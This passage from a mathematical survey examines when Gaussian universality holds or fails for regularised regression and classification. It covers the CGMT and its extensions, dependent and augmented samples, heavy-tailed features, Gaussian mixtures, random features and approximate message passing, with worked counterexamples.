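where $F$ and $H$ are standard Gaussian matrices of sizes $K\times n$ and $K\times p$. When $K=1$, the matrix square roots are the lengths of $w$ and $u$, and the problem is the usual one.

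Gordon's theorem does not justify this replacement. Write $|W|$ for $(W^\top W)^{1/2}$. After a Gaussian term has made the variances equal, the covariance difference is

$$\operatorname{tr}\big[(|U||U'|-U^\top U')(|W'||W|-W'^\top W)\big],$$

which can be negative for $K\ge2$. If $U$ and $W$ each have two orthonormal columns, rotating the columns of $U$ by 60 degrees and those of $W$ by 60 degrees in the opposite sense gives $-1$.

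Bosch and Panahi instead adapt an interpolation argument by Stojnic. They state that the two problems have equal expected optimal values in every dimension if $\psi$ is strictly convex in $W$ and strictly concave in $U$. This fails even for $n=p=K=1$. For example, if $w$ and $u$ range over $[-1,1]$ and $\psi=\tfrac12w^2+w-\tfrac12u^2$, the expected optimal value is $-0.328$ for the primary problem and $-0.308$ for the auxiliary one. Exact error formulas need equality only in the limit. The example does not contradict equality in the limit, but that requires a separate proof.

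In simulations of ridge regression with three or five responses, the test errors predicted by the formulas agreed closely with the observed ones, and the reduced problem contained only $K\times K$ matrices however large $n$ and $p$ were. Bosch and Panahi also treated convolution, in which a small grid of weights slides over an image. A $9\times9$ grid fits into a $20\times20$ image in 144 positions, so each image contributes 144 rows of 81 entries, all taken from the image's 400 pixel values. The predictions again matched the test errors, for up to 100 images. For regression with complex numbers, the auxiliary problem is the original one with vectors of twice the length.

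### Universality for dependent samples

All these extensions assume a Gaussian matrix. Applying their results to non-Gaussian data requires a universality theorem that does not assume independent samples. Mallory and colleagues prove one for logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which they describe as the first for dependent samples in the proportional regime.

Their main theorem concerns block dependence. The samples come in consecutive blocks of a fixed size $k$, such as $k$ visits by the same patient, and different blocks are independent. The Gaussian surrogate keeps the covariances between samples in a block. The proof adapts Saeed and Montanari's continuous path, but it has to remove a whole block from the Gibbs weights instead of one sample, so the scores of $k$ samples appear together. The domain condition therefore becomes a joint one: the sum

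$$\sum_{r=1}^ka_r\,x_{i+r}^\top\theta_r$$

must be close to Gaussian, uniformly over all candidates $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$ and all weights with $\sum_ra_r^2=1$.

If this condition holds and the samples are uncorrelated, the training loss and test error have the same limits as for independent samples. Suppose that a second sample copies the absolute values of the first and gives each feature a fresh random sign. If the features are independent, the condition holds for delocalised candidates, so the two samples can be treated as independent in computing these limits, even though they are strongly dependent. If the second sample is instead the first multiplied by a single random sign, the two are still uncorrelated, but the condition fails because, when both have the same candidate and weight, their scores sum to exactly zero half of the time.

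The other assumptions for the training loss resemble those for independent samples. The features are subgaussian with mean zero, and each label follows the logistic model. When the features are scaled to have variance of order 1, all candidates and the true vector have bounded length and no coordinate larger than a constant times $p^{-r/2}$, for some fixed $r$ between 0 and $\tfrac18$.

Mallory and colleagues assume without proof that the fitted vector satisfies this cap. The ridge penalty bounds the vector's length, but the leave-one-out arguments for single coordinates require independence, and the samples here are dependent. Saeed and Montanari's alternative requires a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the design matrix, but that value is zero if two rows coincide. Yaakoubi and colleagues object that such conditions in effect assume score universality, and they extend that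 objection to this work.

For the test error, Mallory and colleagues also assume that the score of a fresh sample and $x_0^\top\theta^\star$ are close to jointly Gaussian. They also require that, in the Gaussian problem, candidates whose test scores have the wrong variance have a larger training loss. One can verify this with the dependent CGMT. But the classification error also depends on the covariance between the test score and $x_0^\top\theta^\star$, which their condition does not constrain. Their formula for the limiting test error uses the same Gaussian variable for the test score and $x_0^\top\theta^\star$, as if the two were perfectly correlated. Requiring a larger training loss for candidates with the wrong covariance as well would repair the universality argument, since their training-loss theorem holds on any subset of the candidates.

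Two further theorems relax block dependence. Under $m$-dependence, samples more than $m$ positions apart are independent. The proof keeps stretches of $B$ samples and discards the $m$ samples between them, which leaves independent blocks. Discarding these samples changes the minimum by at most about $m/\sqrt B$, which vanishes when $n$ tends to infinity first and then $B$ does. The Gaussian approximation must now hold for any fixed number of consecutive samples.

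The last theorem allows dependence that never vanishes but fades quickly enough with distance, a property called $\beta$-mixing. It requires every sample to be a linear combination of independent subgaussian vectors, as in autoregressive time series, which controls the largest singular value of the design matrix. Distant blocks are only nearly independent and their number grows with $n$, so Mallory and colleagues bound the error from the remaining dependence at each point of the path rather than replacing all the blocks with independent copies at once.

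### How data augmentation correlates the samples

Data augmentation creates block dependence. A user makes $k$ randomly transformed copies of each of $N$ original samples, for instance by cropping or mirroring a photograph, and gives every copy the label of its original. The model then trains on the $n=Nk$ copies.

Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of one copy and $D$ the covariance between two copies of the same original. The surrogate then satisfies

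$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_i,x_{i'})=(C-D)\,\mathbf 1\{i=i'\}+D\,\mathbf 1\{i,i'\text{ share an original}\}.$$

This is a sum of two products for any number of copies. $D$ is the covariance of an original's average copy and $C-D$ describes the variation among its copies, so both are covariance matrices. The dependent CGMT applies with $M=2$ and a factor of 4.

The labels need more care than in ordinary logistic regression because they depend on the original, not the transformed copy. Removing the component along $\theta^\star$ may leave a matrix that is still correlated with the labels, so Mallory and colleagues construct a different projection. If $C^{-1/2}DC^{-1/2}$ is also a projection, the problem reduces to ten scalar equations, which agree with the six equations of Salehi and colleagues when there is no augmentation.

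Random sign flips of a fixed set of coordinates satisfy this condition for uncorrelated features, because two copies are uncorrelated in the flipped coordinates and identical in the others. Permutations of exchangeable coordinates also satisfy it. Cropping, which here means setting random coordinates to zero, does not satisfy it. If 20 per cent of each copy's coordinates are set to zero and the features have variance 1, then $C=0.8I$ and $D=0.64I$, so the matrix is $0.8I$. The dependent CGMT still covers this case, but the equations are longer.

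### What augmentation achieved in simulations

Mallory and colleagues studied the effect of augmentation by fitting logistic regression to simulated data. They did not solve the ten equations, so the experiments do not test them. Every experiment started from 200 original samples and used a small ridge penalty. They reported the classification error minus the error of the true coefficients.

The permutation experiment had 500 features in 50 groups of ten. The features in each group were independent with the same distribution, and their true coefficients were equal. Permuting all ten features of each group reduced the test error substantially, and the error kept falling as the number of copies grew. Permuting only the first eight features of each group gave test errors within the error margins of those without augmentation. Mallory and colleagues averaged the results over 50 repetitions with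 augmentation and 200 without.

A symmetry argument makes the second result plausible, although they call it surprising. If the training set contained every permutation of every sample, permuting the coefficients would not change the loss. By convexity, averaging the coefficients over all these permutations would not raise it, so the fit would have equal coefficients on the permuted features within each group. Permuting all ten features in a group leaves one free coefficient per group, or 50 in total, while permuting only eight leaves three per group, or 150. By the earlier separation threshold, 150 coefficients are usually enough to fit 200 labels perfectly, even if the labels are random, but 50 are very unlikely to be.

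In the experiments with sign flipping and cropping, only some of the true coefficients were non-zero, and the user did not know which. Each sample had 30 copies, and the transformations affected 20 per cent of the coordinates. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the test error with either method was indistinguishable from the error without augmentation.

In another experiment, 80 per cent of the true coefficients were zero and the user knew the positions of some of these. Cropping and sign flipping both always transformed the known positions, along with 20 per cent of the remaining ones. Cropping now beat no augmentation, but sign flipping did not. Mallory and colleagues explain that cropping removes the irrelevant features from the regression, while sign flipping leaves them in. The choice of the remaining coordinates may also matter. Sign flipping always flips the same features, including relevant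 ones, and with many copies it pushes all their coefficients towards zero, whereas cropping draws a new set for each copy.

Mallory and colleagues conclude that augmentation may bring visible gains only when the user knows the full structure of the problem. Their evidence comes from linear classifiers fitted to 200 original samples.

The simulations also tested universality. Training and test errors matched across normal, uniform, gamma, exponential and Student $t$ features, although only the first two distributions are subgaussian and the $t$ distribution, with three degrees of freedom, has an infinite third moment. But in the permutation experiment, when gradient descent used the same step size throughout, the loss curves for uniform and $t$-distributed features differed from those for the other three, and some of these runs needed larger steps to converge. The theorems cover the minimum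 of the loss but not the path an algorithm takes to reach it.

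## Where universality fails

Two feature distributions can have the same mean and covariance and still lead to different errors. The covariance fixes the variance of every projection $\theta^\top x$ but not the shape of its distribution, and most losses depend on the shape.

### Minimisers with non-Gaussian scores

Saeed and Montanari open their paper with two examples in which the minimum training loss changes when Gaussian features replace the original ones. In one of them, each sample has a single non-zero feature, in a random position, which equals $\sqrt p$ or $-\sqrt p$ with equal probability. Each squared feature equals $p$ with probability $1/p$, and the product of two different features is always zero, so the covariance is the identity. The loss is $|\theta^\top x|$, and the candidates are the vectors whose entries all equal $\pm1/\sqrt p$. Every candidate has a loss of exactly 1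 on every sample. With Gaussian features, the training loss of any single candidate tends to $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$, and the minimum over all candidates can only be lower.

These candidates are as delocalised as a vector can be, yet their scores take only the values $\pm1$. A vector drawn uniformly from the unit sphere would give a nearly Gaussian projection, but the candidate set contains no such vector.

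The other example uses independent coin flips $\pm1$ and the loss

$$\ell(t)=\big|1-|t|\big|\ \text{ for } |t|\le2,\qquad \ell(t)=1\ \text{ for } |t|>2,$$

which is zero at $t=\pm1$. The candidates are all unit vectors. The vector $(1,0,\dots,0)$ has a score of $\pm1$ on every sample, so the minimum loss is zero. With Gaussian features, every unit vector has an expected loss of about 0.52. If there are enough samples per feature, uniform convergence keeps the training loss of all unit vectors above a positive constant.

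For coin flips, most unit vectors have nearly Gaussian scores, but the minimiser does not. Saeed and Montanari conclude from their universality theorem that the minimum loss can differ from its Gaussian value essentially only when the minimiser lies outside the domain of Gaussianity.

### Samples of different lengths

The coin-flip example has a non-convex loss, but universality can also fail for ordinary least squares. Let $x_i=r_iz_i$, where $z_i$ is a standard Gaussian vector and the factor $r_i$ equals 0 or $\sqrt2$ with equal probability. The covariance is still the identity because $\mathbb E[r_i^2]=1$, but about half the samples carry no information, and the features of the other half have variance 2.

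Take noise of variance 1 and no penalty, and let $\gamma=p/n$. Applying the Gaussian formula to the $n/2$ informative samples gives an excess prediction error of

$$\frac{p}{2(n/2-p-1)}\ \longrightarrow\ \frac{\gamma}{1-2\gamma},$$

compared with $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ for Gaussian features. Dividing by $\gamma$ gives the squared error per coordinate in the scaling where features have variance $1/n$:

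| Samples per feature | Gaussian features | Factor 0 or $\sqrt2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 2.5 | 1.67 | 5.00 |

The error diverges as the number of samples per feature falls to two, because the number of informative samples then equals the number of unknowns. The training error does not reveal this divergence, since it tends to $1-\gamma$ for both kinds of data. In both cases the residuals occupy $n-p$ dimensions.

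A leave-one-out argument covers any distribution of the factors. Let $S=X^\top X=\sum_ir_i^2z_iz_i^\top$, and let $e$ be the limit of the excess error $\operatorname{tr}S^{-1}$. Write $S_{(i)}$ for $S$ without sample $i$. The formula for the inverse after a rank-one change gives

$$p=\operatorname{tr}(S^{-1}S)=\sum_{i=1}^n r_i^2z_i^\top S^{-1}z_i=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{r_i^2q_i}{1+r_i^2q_i},\qquad q_i=z_i^\top S_{(i)}^{-1}z_i .$$

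Since $z_i$ is independent of $S_{(i)}$, every $q_i$ is close to $e$. Dividing by $n$ gives

$$\gamma=\mathbb E\Big[\frac{r^2e}{1+r^2e}\Big].$$

The fraction is concave in $r^2$. By Jensen's inequality, its expectation is at most $e/(1+e)$ when $\mathbb E[r^2]=1$, so $e\ge\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Unequal sample lengths can therefore only increase the error of least squares.

Han and Shen prove that the increase has no upper limit. In their counterexample, the factor has size $1/L$ with probability $1-1/n$, and otherwise takes a large value that brings its mean square to 1. With 100 samples and $L=10$, the large value is 9.95. With probability 0.37, no sample receives it, so the design is a Gaussian design divided by 10 and the error is 100 times as large. The expected error is therefore at least 36 times the Gaussian one, and a larger $L$ increases the ratio.

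In the simulations, factors of 0 and $\pm\sqrt2$ made the errors of both ridge regression and the Lasso depart from the Gaussian predictions. For ridge regression with $\lambda=1$ and the simulations' ratio of four samples to five features, adding the penalty to the trace calculation gives limits of 0.74 per coordinate for these data and 0.64 for Gaussian features.

Han and Shen trace the failure to the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix. These follow the Marchenko–Pastur law if

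$$\frac1p\big(x^\top Dx-\operatorname{tr}D\big)\to0\quad\text{in probability}$$

for all symmetric matrices $D$ with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. For $D=I$ the condition says that $\|x\|^2/p$ tends to 1, whereas in the example it is close to either 0 or 2. Han and Shen left open whether this condition, or a slightly weaker one, is enough for universality of regularised estimators in general.

Saeed and Montanari's theorem also does not cover this example, because every projection $\theta^\top x$ is a Gaussian variable multiplied by $r$. A surrogate with a separate covariance for each value of $r$ gives the correct error. Conditional on the values of $r$, the rows are exactly Gaussian, so the version of the CGMT for samples from several sources applies.

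### A formula for the test score

In the earlier ridge example with coin-flip features, the test score was nearly a mixture of two Gaussians. Yaakoubi and colleagues describe such cases by splitting the fitted vector into its mean $\mu=\mathbb E[\hat\theta]$ and a random fluctuation. On a fresh sample,

$$x^\top\hat\theta\approx x^\top\mu+\alpha z,\qquad \alpha^2=\operatorname{tr}(C_xC_{\hat\theta}),$$

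where $C_x$ and $C_{\hat\theta}$ are the covariances of $x$ and $\hat\theta$, and $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable independent of the sample. They assume that the fluctuation is Gaussian in the limit. Given $x$, its contribution to the score then has variance $x^\top C_{\hat\theta}x$, which concentrates around $\alpha^2$ because the fluctuation is spread over many directions. A sum of two independent variables is Gaussian only if both are, so the score is Gaussian exactly when $x^\top\mu$ is.

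Fixed-point equations determine $\mu$ and $\alpha$. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the penalty $\rho$ at zero, and define

$$Q=(\nu C_x+H)^{-1},\qquad S=x^\top\mu+\alpha z,\qquad \xi=S-\operatorname{prox}_{\ell_y}(S;\kappa).$$

The equations are

$$\begin{aligned}
\kappa&=\frac1n\operatorname{tr}(C_xQ), & \nu&=\frac{\mathbb E[z\xi]}{\alpha\kappa},\\
\alpha^2&=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(C_xQC_xQ)}{n\kappa^2}\,\mathbb E[\xi^2], & 0&=\nabla\rho(\mu)+\frac1\kappa\,\mathbb E[x\,\xi].
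\end{aligned}$$

For the squared loss, $\xi$ is proportional to $S-y$. In the linear model, all the expectations then involve only means and covariances, so Gaussian features with the same means and covariances give the same $\mu$, $\alpha$ and squared test error. The equations reproduce the values found in the earlier coin-flip example.

Universality can still fail if the test error uses another loss. If that example keeps its penalty and two samples per feature but has no noise and $\theta^\star_1=1$, the prediction error on a fresh sample behaves like $0.56\,x_1+0.18\,z$. Its mean square is 0.35 for both coin-flip and Gaussian features, but its mean absolute value is 0.56 for coin flips and 0.47 for Gaussian features.

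If the training loss is not quadratic, $\xi$ is a non-linear function of the score, and $\mu$ and $\alpha$ can change as well. In the linear model, the residual on a fresh sample is approximately $\varepsilon-x^\top(\mu-\theta^\star)-\alpha z$, so the important quantity is the bias $\mu-\theta^\star$. Without a penalty, the distribution of $\hat\theta-\theta^\star$ does not depend on $\theta^\star$, and its mean is zero for independent symmetric features, so a single large true coefficient is harmless. A ridge penalty pulls that coefficient towards zero and makes the bias point along one feature.

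Yaakoubi and colleagues tested this with 50 samples of 30 independent features, each with a two-peaked distribution. They fitted a linear model with the penalty $\|\theta\|^2$ and the loss

$$(1-\eta)(t-y)^2+\eta\,|t-y|.$$

At $\eta=0$ the test error agreed with that of the Gaussian surrogate, although the scores were not Gaussian. For $\eta>0$ the surrogate no longer predicted the error. The mixed loss has a corner, so it lies outside the paper's own smoothness assumptions. The experiment is also weak evidence about the high-dimensional limit, because 30 features are too few for much averaging. If the largest coefficient of $\theta^\star$ tends to zero, Saeed and Montanari's results for independent features imply that the discrepancy disappears as the dimension grows.

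### What the formula rests on

The fixed-point equations depend on an unproved extension of the CGMT, in which a fresh feature vector replaces the Gaussian vector $h$ in the auxiliary problem. Yaakoubi and colleagues conjecture that the primary and auxiliary values agree in the limit if a growth condition holds and both the auxiliary value and the length of its minimiser concentrate. Gordon's theorem cannot prove this because it compares only Gaussian variables.

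The conjecture as written also needs a correction. Its auxiliary problem uses the same value of $x^\top\mu$ for every sample, so the optimal value generally keeps fluctuating, which violates the concentration condition. The fixed-point equations pair each label $y_i$ with its own value $x_i^\top\mu$, which matches the leave-one-out description of training scores.

The result for the squared loss does not cover the least-squares example with factors 0 and $\sqrt2$, because Yaakoubi and colleagues assume that each sample satisfies a Poincaré inequality, as in Louart's theorem. The function $\|x\|/\sqrt p$ has a gradient of length $1/\sqrt p$, so the inequality limits its variance to order $1/p$. In the example this function is close to 0 or $\sqrt2$ with equal probability, so its variance is about $\tfrac12$. Equal covariances are therefore not enough even for the squared loss, unless quadratic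 forms such as $\|x\|^2/p$ also concentrate. The inequality is sufficient but not necessary, since coin flips violate it and still give the Gaussian error for ridge regression.

### Mixtures and factor models

A fitted vector often aligns with a non-Gaussian direction when the data come from several groups. In *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, Pesce and colleagues studied Gaussian mixtures whose labels depend on a single projection $x^\top\theta^\star$. Whether one Gaussian can replace the mixture depends on how $\theta^\star$ aligns with the means and covariances of the clusters.

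Two equally likely clusters with centres $m$ and $-m$ and identity covariance show how the means matter. If $\theta^\star$ is orthogonal to $m$, swapping the clusters does not change the labels. With a ridge penalty, $\mu$ must then be orthogonal to $m$, so the score is Gaussian and a single surrogate suffices. If $\theta^\star$ points along $m$ and $\|m\|=3$, the projection $x^\top\theta^\star$ has peaks at 3 and $-3$ and lies between $-1$ and 1 for only 2 per cent of samples. A Gaussian with the same variance lies there 25 per cent of the time, so it would make logistic labels much less certain.

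The problem of unequal sample lengths recurs when clusters have different covariances. The example with factors 0 and $\sqrt2$ is an extreme case, with cluster covariances 0 and $2I$. Pesce and colleagues also prove that the least-squares training error has a strong universality property and a simple closed form, just as the training error in that example stayed at $1-\gamma$.

Dandi and colleagues avoid many of these failures by giving each class its own Gaussian, but this requires Gaussian projections within each class. Mai and Liao (2024), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, study a model in which that condition can fail. A sample with label $y=\pm1$ is

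$$x=\sum_{k=1}^p(y\,s_k+e_k)\,v_k ,$$

with fixed vectors $v_k$ and independent factors $e_k$ of mean zero and variance one. Only a fixed number $q$ of the factors are informative, meaning that $s_k\ne0$. The score of a fresh sample behaves like

$$ym+\sum_{k=1}^q\psi_ke_k+\sigma z .$$

The uninformative factors merge into the Gaussian term $\sigma z$, but the fitted vector aligns with the informative ones, so the weights $\psi_k$ do not vanish. The score within a class is non-Gaussian unless the informative factors are Gaussian.

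Suppose there is one informative factor, with $m=2$, $\psi_1=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$. The classification error is 1.1 per cent if the factor is a coin flip and 3.7 per cent if it is Gaussian with the same variance. According to the summary in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, training with the squared loss produces a classifier that is statistically indistinguishable from one trained on the Gaussian mixture, but the two kinds of test data still give different errors.

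Yaakoubi and colleagues recover Mai and Liao's equations as a special case of their own. They also consider samples $x=x_I+x_N$, where $x_N$ is independent Gaussian noise with covariance $C_N$ and the informative part $x_I$ lies in a subspace $F$. For a ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$, the mean $\mu$ lies in $(\lambda I+\nu C_N)^{-1}F$. Only the projection of $x_I$ can make the score non-Gaussian. Suppose $F$ is spanned by the direction $m$ between two class centres. The classifier then points along $m$ if the noise is equal in all directions, and otherwise gives less weight to noisier directions.

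One test of the theory used the raw pixels of MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. One class contained the digits 3 and 6, the other 4 and 7. The scores were clearly non-Gaussian, plausibly because each class combines two digits. Replacing the images with Gaussian data of the same mean and covariance changed the test performance substantially, while predictions from the corrected score distribution closely matched the observed results.

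### Random features with more samples

Universality can fail even if the inputs are Gaussian. With random features of $d$ Gaussian inputs, it can fail when the numbers of samples and features grow in proportion to $d^2$ instead of $d$.

Wen, Hu and colleagues explain the reason in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* with a simpler model, whose features are all the quadratic terms $z_jz_k$ with $j<k$ and $(z_j^2-1)/\sqrt2$. A linear predictor in these features has the form

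$$\frac{z^\top Bz-\operatorname{tr}B}{\sqrt2}=\sum_{i=1}^d b_i\,\frac{g_i^2-1}{\sqrt2},$$

where $B$ is a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues $b_i$ and the $g_i$ are independent standard Gaussians. If $\sum_ib_i^2=1$, the predictor has variance 1 and fourth moment $3+12\sum_ib_i^4$. A standard Gaussian has fourth moment 3. When many small eigenvalues share the variance, the predictor is nearly Gaussian, but with a single eigenvalue equal to 1 its fourth moment is 15.

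A response that depends on one direction of the input, such as $(G^2-1)/\sqrt2$ with $G=\beta^\top z$ and $\|\beta\|=1$, has a matrix with a single non-zero eigenvalue. Ridge regression with order $d^2$ samples learns part of it, and the score behaves like

$$a\,\frac{G^2-1}{\sqrt2}+sZ ,$$

with $Z$ independent of $G$. The Gaussian surrogate gives the correct variance but the wrong shape. Even a perfect fit, with $a=1$ and $s=0$, is positive for only 32 per cent of inputs, compared with 50 per cent for a Gaussian. With order $d$ samples there are too few data to learn the quadratic part, so $a$ tends to zero and the problem disappears.

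Wen and colleagues compared two responses for which the Gaussian surrogate gives identical predictions, a cubic polynomial in $\beta^\top z$ and a random cubic polynomial in all the inputs. They used 50 inputs, 1,250 samples and ReLU features. They trained with either the squared loss or the hinge loss, and tested with either the squared error or the share of wrong signs. The surrogate was accurate in all four combinations for the random polynomial, but for the polynomial in $\beta^\top z$ it was accurate only when both the training loss and the test loss were squared.

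Their corrected surrogate keeps the direction that determines the response and replaces only the rest. With weight vectors $f_j$ and $c_2=\mathbb E[\sigma(Z)(Z^2-1)]/\sqrt2$, feature $j$ becomes

$$\mu_0+\mu_1(f_j^\top\beta)\,G+c_2(f_j^\top\beta)^2\,\frac{G^2-1}{\sqrt2}+\text{a Gaussian term independent of }G .$$

If the response depends on $s$ directions, the surrogate contains $s(s+1)/2$ such quadratic terms. Wen and colleagues prove that the surrogate gives the correct limiting training and test errors for smooth convex losses with a ridge penalty. The theorem requires a polynomial activation function whose linear part shrinks slowly as $d$ grows, so it does not cover the function $\max(x,0)$ from the experiment.

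Given $G$, the corrected surrogate is Gaussian, so the CGMT can again provide exact limits. In binary classification, a purely Gaussian surrogate predicts a decision boundary of one hyperplane, but the corrected surrogate predicts two parallel hyperplanes because a quadratic function of $G$ can change sign at two values.

The correction is unnecessary if the response depends only on nearly Gaussian polynomials of degree two or higher. However, if the label depends on $(\beta^\top z)^2$, treating this square as Gaussian gives a wrong surrogate, even with order $d$ samples. Keeping $\beta^\top z$ as the variable and computing the label from it gives a correct one.

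### Features with heavy tails

Han and Shen suggested that universality for independent Student $t$ entries might break down near three degrees of freedom, where their simulated errors departed from the Gaussian predictions. For ridge regression the limit must be lower. Their signal had independent Gaussian coefficients, so the error depends on the design only through the eigenvalues of its sample covariance. These eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law whenever the entries are i.i.d. with finite variance, which a $t$ distribution has above two degrees of freedom.

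The drift is more likely a finite-sample effect. At 2.5 degrees of freedom and 1,200 samples, about 16 per cent of the variance comes from standardised entries larger than $\sqrt{1200}$, and a single entry of that size can noticeably influence a coefficient. At 3.5 degrees of freedom the share is about 1 per cent.

If the variance is infinite, there is no covariance for a Gaussian surrogate to match. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise I.I.D. Heavy-Tailed Data*, study independent symmetric features with

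$$\mathbb P(|X|>t)\approx Ct^{-\alpha},\qquad 0<\alpha<2 ,$$

where $\alpha$ now denotes the tail index. They divide predictions by $p^{1/\alpha}$ instead of $\sqrt p$ to keep them at a stable size. Sums of many such features do not become Gaussian. They approach a symmetric $\alpha$-stable distribution, a family that includes the Cauchy distribution at $\alpha=1$. The prediction error on a fresh sample, leaving out its noise, behaves like

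$$q^{1/\alpha}S_\alpha,\qquad q=\lim\frac1p\sum_{j=1}^p|\hat\theta_j-\theta^\star_j|^\alpha ,$$

where $S_\alpha$ is a standard $\alpha$-stable variable. Its variance is infinite, so the squared test error is infinite too.

Takanami and colleagues' main result is a different kind of universality, in which the stable distribution replaces the Gaussian as the common limit. For a strongly convex penalty and a squared or Lipschitz loss, $q$ depends on the feature distribution only through $\alpha$ and $C$. They derived this with the replica method from statistical physics, which does not give a rigorous proof. In simulations with 256 features and a Huber loss, stable, Pareto and Student $t$ features with the same tails all gave errors close to those predicted.

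The fitted coefficients no longer follow a single proximal operator. Each column of the scaled design matrix contains on average about $Cn/p$ entries larger than 1, a number that stays finite as the dimensions grow. Some coefficients meet several such entries and others none. In the limiting problem, the error $u$ of a coefficient with true value $\theta$ minimises

$$\lambda\big[r(\theta+u)-r(\theta)\big]+\sqrt{\hat Q}\,\zeta u+\hat{\mathcal R}(u),$$

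where $r$ is the penalty for one coefficient and $\zeta$ is standard Gaussian. Both the scale $\hat Q$ and the convex function $\hat{\mathcal R}$ are random and differ between coefficients. For Gaussian features $\hat Q$ is a constant and $\hat{\mathcal R}$ is a fixed parabola, which leads back to the proximal operator.

Heavy-tailed features improve typical predictions but make large errors more common. As $n/p$ grows, the median size of the prediction error falls like $(n/p)^{-1/\alpha}$, compared with $(n/p)^{-1/2}$ for Gaussian features. When $\alpha=1$, ten times as many samples per feature reduce the median error by a factor of 10, compared with 3.2 for Gaussian features. The probability of an error above a fixed size also falls by a factor of 10, which is much slower than the exponential decay in $n/p$ for Gaussian features. Typical predictions improve because an extreme entry in the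 training data makes one coefficient much easier to estimate, but large errors remain because an extreme entry in a new sample may multiply the error in another coefficient.

The dependence between the features still matters. Takanami and colleagues compared independent heavy-tailed features with Gaussian vectors, each multiplied by a heavy-tailed factor chosen so that the sample lengths had the same limiting distribution. For Gaussian coefficients and noise, the best possible estimator has a larger $q$ when the features in each sample share a factor, because the large values are then concentrated in fewer samples. The difference shrinks as $n/p$ grows. With $\alpha=1$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, both values of $q$ approach $0.80\,\sigma p/n$.

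## Limits of the min-max method and other ways to prove universality

Universality and the CGMT can fail independently of each other. In the least-squares example where half the samples are zero, universality fails, but the version of the CGMT for samples from several sources still gives the exact error. In the simulations with the non-convex tanh loss, Gaussian and non-Gaussian features gave almost the same errors, but the two-sided CGMT cannot compute those errors.

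### What the min-max method requires

The min-max method requires the Gaussian matrix $G$ to enter the problem through a bilinear term $u^\top Gw$. A two-layer network with $K$ trained hidden units violates this only mildly, since its predictions depend on the data through $X\Theta$, where $\Theta$ has one column of weights per unit. But the same matrix then multiplies $K$ columns instead of one, and Gordon's conditions fail for the natural auxiliary problem. Multinomial regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes, has the same difficulty even though its loss is convex. In a network, the loss is also non-convex in $\Theta$, and the number of columns grows with the dimension if the width does.

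Without convexity, only the lower-tail bound remains. Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, note that this gives a lower bound on the minimum training loss that is generally not tight.

The binary perceptron shows how loose the bound can be. The task is to find a vector $s$ of $N$ signs $\pm1$ that satisfies $M=\alpha N$ random inequalities $Gs\ge0$. With $w=s/\sqrt N$, a solution exists exactly when

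$$\min_{w\in\{\pm1/\sqrt N\}^N}\ \max_{u\ge0,\ \|u\|\le1}\ -u^\top Gw$$

equals zero. Since $-G$ has the same distribution as $G$, the auxiliary value is

$$\max\Big(0,\ \|g_+\|-\frac{\|h\|_1}{\sqrt N}\Big)\approx\sqrt N\,\max\Big(0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{\alpha}{2}}-\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\Big),$$

where $g_+$ keeps the positive entries of $g$ and sets the others to zero. This value is positive when $\alpha>4/\pi\approx1.27$, so Gaussian comparison excludes solutions only above that density. A simple count does better. Each sign vector satisfies all the inequalities with probability $2^{-M}$, so the expected number of solutions is $2^{N-M}$, which tends to zero for $\alpha>1$. The true limit is about 0.833, according to Zhang and Li (2026), in *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron*.

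Even for a convex problem, the auxiliary problem is useful only if it reduces to a few scalars. For example, a Lasso penalty with correlated features leaves a high-dimensional proximal operator after whitening. Asgari and colleagues use a different method, but they too assume uncorrelated features whenever the objective contains a penalty. Another hard case is a design matrix whose independent entries all have different variances. If the table of variances is a sum of $L$ non-negative products, the CGMT for dependent data applies with a factor of $2^L$, but for a general table $L$ can grow with the dimension.

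Finally, the min-max method requires showing that the fixed-point equations have a unique solution. Salehi and colleagues assumed uniqueness for logistic regression with general penalties. For the maximum margin, the proof relied on an auxiliary infinite-dimensional convex problem, and Asgari and colleagues use a similar problem to prove uniqueness for convex losses. Any method that ends in such equations has to address uniqueness, but a proof of universality alone need not.

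### Other routes to the same equations

Approximate message passing is an iterative algorithm whose behaviour one can track exactly on Gaussian data. For ridge regression, let the entries of $X$ have variance $1/n$ and let $t$ be the effective threshold from the CGMT analysis. The algorithm starts at $\theta^0=0$ with $r^0=y$ and repeats

$$\theta^{k+1}=\frac{\theta^k+X^\top r^k}{1+t},\qquad r^{k+1}=y-X\theta^{k+1}+\frac pn\cdot\frac{1}{1+t}\,r^k .$$

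The last term, called the Onsager correction, cancels the dependence that builds up because every step uses the same matrix. As a result, $\theta^k+X^\top r^k$ behaves like the true coefficients plus Gaussian noise of variance $\tau_k^2$, and these variances follow a recursion known as state evolution:

$$\tau_{k+1}^2=\sigma^2+\frac pn\cdot\frac{t^2\rho^2+\tau_k^2}{(1+t)^2}.$$

This is the equation for $\tau^2$ from the CGMT calculation, turned into an iteration. In the earlier example with two samples per feature and $\lambda=1$, the iterates are 1.500, 1.302, 1.283 and 1.281, and the last matches the limiting test error to three decimals.

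The methods agree because, as Yaakoubi and colleagues observe, the equations from random matrix theory and message passing are often the optimality conditions of the auxiliary problem in another form. In 2026 Malik and Hassibi also derived message passing from the CGMT. The methods differ mainly in which models they treat rigorously.

Message passing describes an estimator only if the algorithm converges to it. Without convexity, convergence usually needs a separate proof for each problem, and the algorithm reaches only some of the local minima. Leave-one-out arguments require that removing one sample hardly moves the minimiser, which is also difficult to guarantee for a non-convex loss.

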